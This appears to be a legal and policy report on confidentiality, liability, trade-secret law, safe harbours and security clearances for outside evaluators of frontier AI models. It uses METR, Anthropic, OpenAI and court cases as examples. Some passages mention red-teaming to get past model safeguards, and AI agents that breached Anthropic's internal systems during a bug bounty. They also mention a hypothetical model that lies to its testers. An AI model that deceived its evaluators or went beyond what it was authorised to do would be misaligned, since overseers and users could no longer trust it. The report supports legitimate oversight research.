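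Stony Brook University, part of New York's state system, warns its researchers that they may lose the exemption by accepting certain conditions, even verbally. These include "Prepublication Review", "Sponsor Approvals or Conditions on Publication or Information" and "Foreign National Controls or Approvals". OpenAI's agreements with evaluators would raise several of these problems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A developer that tried to exclude the foreign postdoc in case (c) because of their nationality would be imposing the third condition.

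This conflict is much older than frontier AI. In *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a task force of two American university associations reported that sponsors' clauses restricting publication or the use of foreign nationals had increased significantly over three years.

Compromise is possible because the export regulations let a sponsor review a paper only to check for proprietary information it supplied to the researchers. MedSense's contract included a 30-day review of this kind. Anthropic's October terms for METR, which limit removals to predefined categories and include no veto, are fairly close to it. A university might accept something similar, though probably not a developer's right to block a conclusion. The exemption would cover only the research results, so any controlled technical information the developer supplied would still be subject to the export rules.

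### What an institution can pay

Private universities lack state immunity, and some are rich enough to pay a large claim, so they have a strong reason not to accept liability. Carnegie Mellon University's *Indemnification* says the university refuses mutual indemnities because it "cannot place our endowment at risk". The risk it describes is lawsuits over a company's commercial use of research, but a leaked frontier model could be a much larger one.

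A small nonprofit might accept liability for a leak, but it could never cover the loss from a stolen model. METR is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware, according to its *Privacy Notice*. Creditors of such a corporation can generally reach only its own assets, not those of its donors or staff, unless those people did something wrong themselves.

Suppose a thief copies a model through a nonprofit evaluator's systems and the developer loses $1 billion. The evaluator has $20 million in assets and $10 million in insurance. These figures are invented.

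- The developer can recover at most $30 million, or 3 percent of its loss.
- If an insider stole the model, the insurer may refuse to pay, because policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing. The maximum then falls to $20 million, or 2 percent.

The cap also weakens the evaluator's incentive to prevent a theft. Suppose better security would cost it $400,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of this theft from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That would save the developer an average of $5 million a year. But the evaluator has only $20 million to lose, so it would save an average of $100,000 a year, a quarter of what the security costs. If a lawsuit were its only worry, it would not pay for the improvement. Raising the damages in the contract from $1 billion to $10 billion would make no difference, because the evaluator would still have only $20 million to lose.

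### An evaluator's own reason to prevent leaks

An evaluator held responsible for a leak can lose developers' permission to access their models as well as money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June is mainly about its first Frontier Risk Report, which METR could not have written without access from four developers.

Suppose the evaluator in the example would lose $100 million worth of work if developers stopped trusting it. The same security improvement would then save it an average of $500,000 a year in lost access alone, more than the $400,000 cost. The result depends entirely on the invented $100 million, but the reasoning explains why a small organisation might take expensive precautions even without a realistic threat of a lawsuit.

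METR takes unusual care with its information, assigning it to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The scheme covers the data categories in METR's account of the 2026 incidents, as well as others such as policy work, funding and relationships with developers. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember what is secret.

METR uses codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models. Staff refer to the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Only the researchers on an evaluation can query the model and read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. These restrictions limit what an employee can reveal by accident or steal.

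METR trains staff with mock questioning and gives them standard replies to sensitive questions. Staff may discuss a company's published safety plan but should avoid sweeping judgments that might draw on private knowledge. METR logs and reviews each slip and near miss, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. The praise may be as useful as the log, because employees who expect only punishment have a reason to hide mistakes.

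METR also lets staff reach most of its systems only from approved devices, restricts which programs its computers can run, tests its security at least once a year and gets security advice from outside experts.

### Two near misses

METR published this policy in February 2026 and had its two security incidents within the next three months. The March theft of its access key bypassed the controls on METR's own machines, though the silos confined the damage to public models. METR had no bill to alert it to the theft because, it says, the model developer had given it the stolen credits for free. METR also says it could not set a spending limit on the key.

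METR cut off the researcher's access, wiped their laptop and told the developer. METR's account mentions no demand for compensation. It has since introduced a security review for researchers who put applications online and set up spending alerts where possible.

After a warning in May that hackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. Its data silos had already failed in one place, because the public-model database also held some sensitive data. METR took the flawed link to that database offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. A security researcher later reported the flaw, and METR paid them a bounty. The attackers had probed the same link in passing but apparently didn't find the flaw.

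METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public applications to a separate system and increased its monitoring. It did this without a lawsuit, as far as its account shows, which supports the view that evaluators police themselves. But METR also depended on developers' trust before March and still made both mistakes, so an organisation can have a strong motive to be careful without knowing where its weak points are.

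### What liability adds

For an evaluator like METR, the threat of damages probably adds little to the threat of lost access, since an organisation that has to close because developers no longer trust it has little left to lose in court. Liability matters more once the relationship has ended, when the evaluator no longer expects to be invited back but still holds secrets that a contract can require it to protect.

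A university department has plenty of other work and would survive losing access to one developer's model. The threat of damages could therefore add the most deterrence here, but immunity and university policy also make universities the hardest institutions to hold liable.

The duties in the contract may be more useful than the threat of damages. A developer can require a security review before an evaluator puts anything online, or require the evaluator to report a breach promptly, and can suspend access if the evaluator doesn't comply. METR formalised its own review only after the March theft, so an earlier contractual requirement might have helped. An insurer may ask for similar precautions before it covers an evaluator.

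Heavy liability also has drawbacks. METR's public account of its mistakes helps other evaluators avoid them, but an organisation facing a large claim would probably have its lawyers write a much shorter one. Unlimited liability might also drive small nonprofits out of the field and leave evaluation to large consulting firms, which can pay claims but usually depend on their clients for income. A moderate cap on liability, combined with specific security duties, seems better for both sides.

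### Researchers without an institution

The independent researcher in case (d) uses only the public interface and receives no secrets, so no institution needs to answer for a leak. If such a researcher wanted to see an unreleased model, they could sign an NDA, but a developer could recover only what the researcher owns, and no employer would train them, manage their laptop or discipline them. They also have no state immunity, so a developer could sue them more easily than it could sue a Maryland professor, though probably for less money.

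One solution is to work through an organisation that developers already trust. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to METR's account on beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt had an employer, but a researcher without one could join an evaluation in the same way.

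The host organisation can then apply its own training and access rules to the visitor. But it doesn't automatically become liable for the visitor, because employers' liability for their staff generally doesn't extend to independent contractors. A developer that wants the host to answer for a visiting researcher has to put that in the contract.

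## Trade-secret and computer-crime law

An NDA binds only the people who sign it, and some universities are immune from suits over one. Trade-secret and computer-crime laws apply to everyone, and the main US statutes treat an outside evaluator no more leniently than an employee who takes the same secret. One premise of the argument for keeping outsiders at a distance is that developers can punish them less reliably. If that is true, the reasons must be practical. An outsider's leak may be harder to notice or prove, or the leaker may live in a country that won't extradite them.

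### What a developer has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over the theft of a trade secret. The information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which a frontier developer can easily show.

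The developer then has to prove misappropriation, meaning someone acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission when they knew or should have known that they had no right to. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. The independent researcher in case (d), who works out part of a model's design by questioning the public version, has therefore probably not misappropriated a trade secret.

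A person can also misappropriate a secret they obtained honestly. An evaluator who learns a training method during an authorised assessment and later describes it to a rival misappropriates it by breaching confidence. The rival is also liable if it knew, or had reason to know, where the information came from.

A developer that wins can recover its losses and the rival's gains. If it can't prove either, the court can award a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost. This helps when a leaked method is hard to value, although the parties may disagree widely about the royalty because nobody would have sold such a licence. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount. In extraordinary cases, it can order officials to seize copies of the secret before the defendant learns of the lawsuit.

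### Sharing secrets without an NDA

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If a developer emails its training logs to a postdoc without any agreement, for example, it may have no claim against the postdoc or anyone to whom the postdoc forwards them. Courts sometimes infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances, but a developer can avoid relying on that by getting a promise of confidentiality first.

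A developer can lose trade-secret protection by failing to follow its own NDA. Convolve, a small technology company, showed its methods for controlling disk drives to Compaq and Seagate under an agreement that required it to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that anything it had said aloud was confidential. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that Convolve had lost trade-secret protection for the information it failed to confirm. An evaluator who interviews engineers hears a great deal that nobody writes down, so a developer with a similar clause could lose protection for much of it. A contract that treats all non-public information as confidential avoids this problem, which is one legitimate reason for a broad definition.

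Trade-secret law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrecy. Courts consider passwords, confidentiality labels, agreements and limits on who can open a file, and one successful theft does not show that the precautions were inadequate. Many of the controls on embedded evaluators, such as company laptops and withheld categories of information, would therefore also help a developer in court. The same test applies to how a developer treats its employees. If all staff could browse its training methods without restriction, a person accused of stealing them, whether an engineer or a visitor, could argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures. The law gives developers a reason to use contracts and controls, but not to refuse outsiders who accept them.

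### Espionage, theft and hacking

The federal criminal code prohibits stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign state (economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831) or anyone other than the owner (trade-secret theft, 18 U.S.C. 1832). Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, concerns how a person got into a computer and applies even if the information was not a trade secret.

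| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about intent | Maximum for an individual, per count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The person knowingly took the secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years and $5 million |
| Trade-secret theft | The person knowingly took the secret, meant someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed | 10 years and, usually, $250,000 |
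| Obtaining information by unauthorised access (CFAA) | The person intentionally entered a computer, or part of one, without permission | One year for a first offence; five if it was for profit, furthered another crime or involved information worth over $5,000 |

The intent requirements exclude some leakers. A researcher who exposes a file by mistake commits none of these crimes. Someone who sends a journalist proof that a developer skipped a safety test may not have committed trade-secret theft either, because prosecutors would have to show that the leaker intended someone to profit. They would have an easier case against someone who sent a competitor documents describing a valuable training method.

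The Supreme Court read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a Georgia police sergeant did not violate the act by searching a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database. An evaluator who copies a document they are allowed to open, intending to sell it, may therefore be guilty of trade-secret theft but probably not of hacking. An evaluator who uses a colleague's password to open a forbidden folder could be guilty of both. The same would be true of an employee.

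The Court did not decide whether a written policy can put a file off limits without a technical barrier. A developer that wants the CFAA's protection should therefore use a technical barrier as well as a written policy.

### *United States v. Linwei Ding*

The best-known prosecution over AI secrets involved an employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. While still at Google, Ding received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded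 another, Zhisuan, to train large AI models.

Google did not discover most of this for about 19 months. According to the March 2024 indictment, it noticed a new set of uploads in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said they were a record of past work and signed a statement claiming to have deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched Ding's older network activity and found the earlier uploads. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, a day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

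Under the theft statute, taking a trade secret with the necessary intent is a crime even if the taker never sells it. Ding's lawyer told the jury about the files, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

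On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, acquitting Ding of all seven counts for insufficient evidence. Chhabria had ruled before trial that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported, but prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit one. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

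The seven theft convictions stood, each carrying a maximum sentence of 10 years. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Chhabria also imposed a fine. Business Today reports it as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500. By October, Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

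Other thieves have received longer sentences. According to the Justice Department, Chenguang Gong, an engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files on missile-detection and related technology from a research company near Los Angeles. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 46 months, the department said. Judges consider the value of the secret and what the thief meant to do with it, so the statutory maximum is a poor guide to the sentence a leaker will receive.

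Ding's case suggests that employing someone doesn't make secrets safe. Google had hired Ding, ran the network and could inspect its own logs, yet it took a year and a half to find the copying. It still had the old logs, though, and they made the theft much easier to prove. A developer could keep similar logs of an embedded evaluator's laptop, but not of the postdoc's university computer.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

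Proving that a person took a secret is easier than proving that a rival received it. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li stole secrets about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI also asked the court for an emergency order to keep Li from starting there (Daily Journal, *xAI seeks emergency order blocking ex-engineer from joining OpenAI*, 2025). Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. No final judgment against Li seems to have been reported.

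In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had poached several employees to get xAI's trade secrets. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it contained too little about OpenAI's own conduct. She wrote that "xAI does not allege any facts indicating that OpenAI induced" the employees to steal (quoted in Reuters, *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026)). xAI asked for six months to investigate, but Lin refused and said the company should have looked into the facts before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

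The amended complaint concentrated on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI approached it. Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that this does not imply a request for secrets. On June 15 she dismissed the case for good, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. It has since asked xAI to pay its legal fees. xAI has appealed, and in its opening brief in August it argued that Lin had misapplied the Defend Trade Secrets Act and discounted supporting allegations about other former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

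Even if xAI wins the appeal, it will still have to prove its case. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects that one of the hardest questions will be how a company can show that a rival's model used its secrets.

A leak by an evaluator could be even harder to trace. An evaluator who has worked with four companies may legitimately know four similar methods, any of which could be the source of what a fifth company learns. Anthropic's requirement that METR wall off its team would help by narrowing the list of people who could have leaked a method.

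### Reaching a leaker abroad

US trade-secret law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or if any act furthering the offence took place in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a civil suit by Motorola against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia. Hytera had promoted its radios at US trade shows, so Motorola could claim damages on worldwide sales.

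A judgment is much less useful if the leaker and their assets are in a country that won't enforce it. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. This matters most for case (c), the foreign postdoc, who may plan to go home when the fellowship ends. But the problem depends on residence and nationality rather than employment. Ding was an employee and nearly left for Beijing too, and a US citizen at METR is easier to prosecute than a foreign engineer who has gone home.

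Sanctions can reach some people and companies that the courts cannot. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including Zhisuan and the investment firm MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This could hurt a start-up that wants American investors, but it would matter little to an intelligence service.

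### Has anyone sued an outside safety researcher?

In reported cases, no frontier developer appears to have sued an outside safety researcher under trade-secret or hacking law, and no prosecutor appears to have charged one. This is weak evidence about how often such researchers leak, because outsiders had little access to developers' secrets before 2026 and companies often settle disputes privately.

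In the closest incident, intruders used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model without authorisation through a contractor's access. The contractor evaluates Anthropic's models, and the login reportedly belonged to a member of the same online forum as the intruders, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Using someone else's login carries much more legal risk than misusing one's own. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the hacking conviction of David Nosal, a former recruiter whose associates had used a current employee's password to get into their old firm's database.

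Technology companies have sued outside critics in other fields. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the nonprofit had breached a contract and violated the CFAA in the way it collected its data. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its speech. The nonprofit won at that stage but still had to pay lawyers, and a small group of AI researchers might well avoid a project that could lead to a similar suit.

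### Can a dangerous behaviour be a trade secret?

Trade-secret law does not protect the economic value a developer gets from keeping customers unaware of a model's faults. For example, if an evaluator finds that an unreleased model lies to its testers, the developer would probably prefer to keep this quiet, and the information may well have that kind of value, since customers might leave if they knew.

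In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court accepted that safety data could be trade secrets. Monsanto had given the government test results on the health and environmental effects of its pesticides, which a competitor could use to get its own product approved without paying for the tests. But the Court added in a footnote that if disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss does not count as the taking of a trade secret, because it comes from the product's lower value to consumers and not from losing an edge over competitors.

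On this reasoning, the finding that a model deceives people would usually not be a trade secret by itself, though the supporting evidence might be. A description of the reward that led the model to lie could save a rival months of failed experiments, and courts have long recognised that knowing what doesn't work can be valuable. A transcript might reveal an unreleased ability. If the model is public, however, anyone can look for the behaviour, and a finding that outsiders can readily reproduce isn't secret.

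A conclusion can't always be separated from its evidence. The finding "The model became deceptive after its developer began training it on its own research" would alarm the public and also be useful to a competitor. No court appears to have decided how to treat such a finding about a frontier model. In *xAI v. Bonta*, a related case before a federal appeals court, xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets. The Knight Institute argues in a brief filed in July (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026) that such laws can break up companies' monopoly on information about how their systems work.

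Developers don't have to rely on trade-secret law to keep an evaluator quiet, because a contract can also restrict information that is merely embarrassing. OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models may do this. But if a developer defended such a ban by calling every finding a trade secret, the law probably wouldn't support that claim. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives evaluators immunity when they disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law.

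### Researchers with no contract

Researchers like the one in case (d) agree only to the terms of service that every customer accepts, but those terms can still restrict their research. OpenAI's terms, for instance, have forbidden users to bypass its safety measures, and researchers test those measures by trying to bypass them.

Breaking a website's terms of service is unlikely to be a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test them for discrimination, although the sites' terms prohibited it. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that this would not violate the provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that concerned them. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. But the department can change that policy, and the policy does not stop a company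 from suing.

A developer is more likely to close the researcher's account than to sue. After the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce stills from well-known films, the company repeatedly banned Southen. A developer can do this without going to court, and a researcher who needs the model to finish a study could lose months of work.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The developer could let a trusted third party, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or offer an independent appeal against suspensions. Outside review matters because if the developer alone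 judges good faith, it can favour researchers it likes. More than a hundred researchers signed an accompanying open letter.

In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a different group of co-authors called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover dangerous behaviour as well as conventional security bugs, and a central body to pass reports to every developer affected. A technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a researcher who reports it only to the first company leaves the others exposed.

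One objection to a safe harbour is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Clear conditions would partly address this, since someone who steals data or sells an exploit would not meet them. Honest research and misuse are harder to tell apart while they are happening, because the first hundred prompts may look the same. A developer that promised never to suspend a self-declared researcher would make misuse easier, which is probably why the 2024 proposal relies on prior approval and appeals.

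The industry has adopted some of these ideas. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page lists both papers among the recommendations it follows. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt the safe harbour agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if others sue them. The safe harbour applies only to systems the company owns or controls.

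Frontier developers have been more cautious. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects outside testers by application and decides what work to commission from them, sometimes as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites anyone to report ways around its models' safeguards, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered selected participants up to $25,000 for a technique that broadly defeated them. For its older disclosure programme, which closed in May, Anthropic (2026) had accepted HackerOne's standard safe harbour but not the AI version of it. It is unclear whether Anthropic's current programme includes the AI version.

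A paid invitation helps the people who get one, but it does less for an academic who wants to study something the developer hasn't asked about and needs to know beforehand whether they will lose their account for doing the work.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

A safe harbour protects people who follow its rules, so it matters who decides whether they did. In October 2026 Anthropic had a dispute over this with Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Cathedral had used AI agents to test Anthropic's defences under the company's bug-bounty programme, and reached parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours.

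Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access but said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Cathedral said in its draft report that it had seen salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

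Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, says that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully complying with the programme, not disclosing everything it had done in Anthropic's systems, and exaggerating the national-security implications. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

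In its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum necessary to prove that a flaw exists. The rule is sensible but leaves room for argument. Reading one salary record may prove the flaw exists, but looking further might show the company how serious it is. Some of the affected software also came from other suppliers. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor Statement* warns researchers that a company cannot authorise tests on third parties' infrastructure and that its promise does not bind them. A supplier could therefore bring a claim against a tester even if the tester's work satisfied Anthropic.

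If Cathedral broke the rules, it might have lost its authorisation and therefore some of its protection under the CFAA. Neither side has published enough to settle that, and no lawsuit or charge appears to have followed. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view does not resolve Anthropic's complaint, because a tester can find a real flaw and still go too far in proving it.

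Both companies also had commercial reasons for their positions. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and government agencies, so an alarming result was good publicity, while Anthropic was about to go public. An independent reviewer with access to the logs could have checked what Cathedral did, much as Longpre and colleagues wanted an outsider to hear appeals over suspended accounts. Cathedral has raised $160 million and can afford to argue with Anthropic. A graduate student facing the same accusation probably couldn't, and might decide not to report the next flaw.

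## Whether defence security clearances could be extended to outside AI researchers

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. US defence agencies have long used clearances to share secrets with people outside the government, including engineers at private companies and some university scientists. A cleared person who leaks classified information can face tougher penalties than an NDA or trade-secret law provides. But the clearance system exists to protect the government's secrets, and most of what a frontier developer wants to protect belongs to the developer. Extending clearances to outside evaluators therefore may not answer the complaint that developers can't screen or punish them properly.

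### How a person gets a clearance

Individuals can't apply for a clearance on their own and need a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them (USFCR, *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, 2026). A 1995 executive order limits agencies to clearing only as many people as their work requires. The clearance level depends on how much harm a disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

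The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. It asks about past homes and jobs, relatives and friends abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use, mental health and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations. It searches police, court, credit and intelligence records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them.

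An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 published guidelines, which RAND, a US research organisation, advises applicants to read in full. The table groups the guidelines and gives invented examples of what an AI researcher might have to explain.

| Guidelines | What an AI researcher might have to explain |
|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference | Parents in China, or a grant from a foreign university |
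| Personal conduct, criminal conduct, sexual behaviour, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions | Cannabis use that California law permits |
| Financial considerations, outside activities | Large debts, or paid advice to a foreign AI company |
| Handling protected information, use of information technology | A past breach of an NDA, or testing a system without its owner's permission |

Adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person, including how long ago any misconduct happened and whether the applicant admitted it. They resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so a researcher with close family in a rival country may be refused clearance without having done anything wrong.

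A successful applicant signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the US government that normally lasts for life. The clearance still doesn't entitle its holder to see any particular secret. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever controls the information must first decide that the holder needs it for an official task.

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and terrorism records for new problems. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers.

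### The employer's clearance

The researcher's employer usually needs a facility clearance as well. The National Industrial Security Program sets the rules for contractors with access to classified material. Under those rules, a company, university or nonprofit can get a clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires classified information. The organisation then has to get its senior managers cleared, appoint a security officer, disclose any foreign ownership or influence and agree to government inspections.

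METR could in principle seek a lighter form of facility clearance, under which its staff would see classified material only at someone else's approved site. It wouldn't need secure rooms of its own, but it would still need a sponsor and work that involves classified government information.

A self-employed researcher can avoid the facility requirement by becoming a consultant to a cleared company, which then treats the consultant much like an employee for security purposes. This makes a cleared organisation responsible for the researcher, so the defence system already handles one of the problems that outsiders pose for AI developers.

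### How long it takes

DCSA's latest averages for contractors' staff, which ClearanceJobs reports, cover the whole process:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Official vetting times can look much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. Those figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a recruitment site's blog, GAO also found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate.

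The Performance Accountability Council estimates from incomplete data that about 80 percent of workers going through federal vetting can start work before a final decision, because an agency can accept a preliminary one. Delays may still get worse. DCSA's pending investigations rose from about 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June, partly because continuous vetting had produced more alerts to resolve.

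The security clearance system is so large that a few hundred AI evaluators would add little to its workload. About 3.7 million people had clearances at the end of the 2023 fiscal year, including some 1.26 million at Top Secret, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), which credits the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Fewer people than that have access to classified information. The government's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* counts people with current access separately from those who are eligible but don't have it.

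### The penalties behind a clearance

People who lose a clearance usually lose any job that requires one. The most serious breaches can lead to prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes people who pass information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to it. The usual maximum is 10 years in prison for each count. Spying for a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in limited circumstances, the death penalty.

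The act covers leakers whom trade-secret law would probably not. Prosecutors don't have to show that the leaker wanted anyone to profit, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence, so someone who leaks for reasons of conscience can go to prison. One clause also applies to people who lose defence information through gross negligence, although prosecutors rarely use it.

However, liability under the Espionage Act depends on what someone leaked, whether or not they had a clearance. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the US aviation industry for Germany, because he had used sources that the government had not tried to keep secret. No court appears to have decided whether the act protects a training method that only a private company keeps secret. Clearing an evaluator to study unclassified models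 might therefore require a government background investigation without adding many penalties for leaks.

Some cleared people, especially in intelligence, must also submit their writing to the government before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but the Supreme Court still ruled that Snepp had broken a promise to the agency and had to hand over the profits. A developer suing over an NDA would find it very difficult to recover profits without proving that a secret had been revealed.

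### What government investigators can find

The case for clearing outside researchers depends on clearances screening people better than private checks do. Clearances are probably better at detecting spies, because private screening firms can't search intelligence files.

A government check could also avoid the disclosure duties in California's background-report law. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and give the developer only a recommendation about access.

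Some security specialists are trying to create a private version of government clearances. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose five levels of vetting for people at AI companies, from basic checks to verified interviews with the person and their referees. The standard aims to stop a foreign state that might commit 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to an operation. The draft describes its vetting as the best feasible private substitute for government clearances but leaves open whether any such substitute would be good enough. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the project, so developers are at least considering the question.

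Clearances are less useful against other leakers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that government screening looks mainly for espionage and terrorism and may miss people who are careless or need money. Old or incomplete records can also lead officials to flag innocent people, and spies are just as rare among evaluators when the government does the checking. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance could still have made the mistake that exposed METR's access key, and cleared people sometimes leak on purpose.

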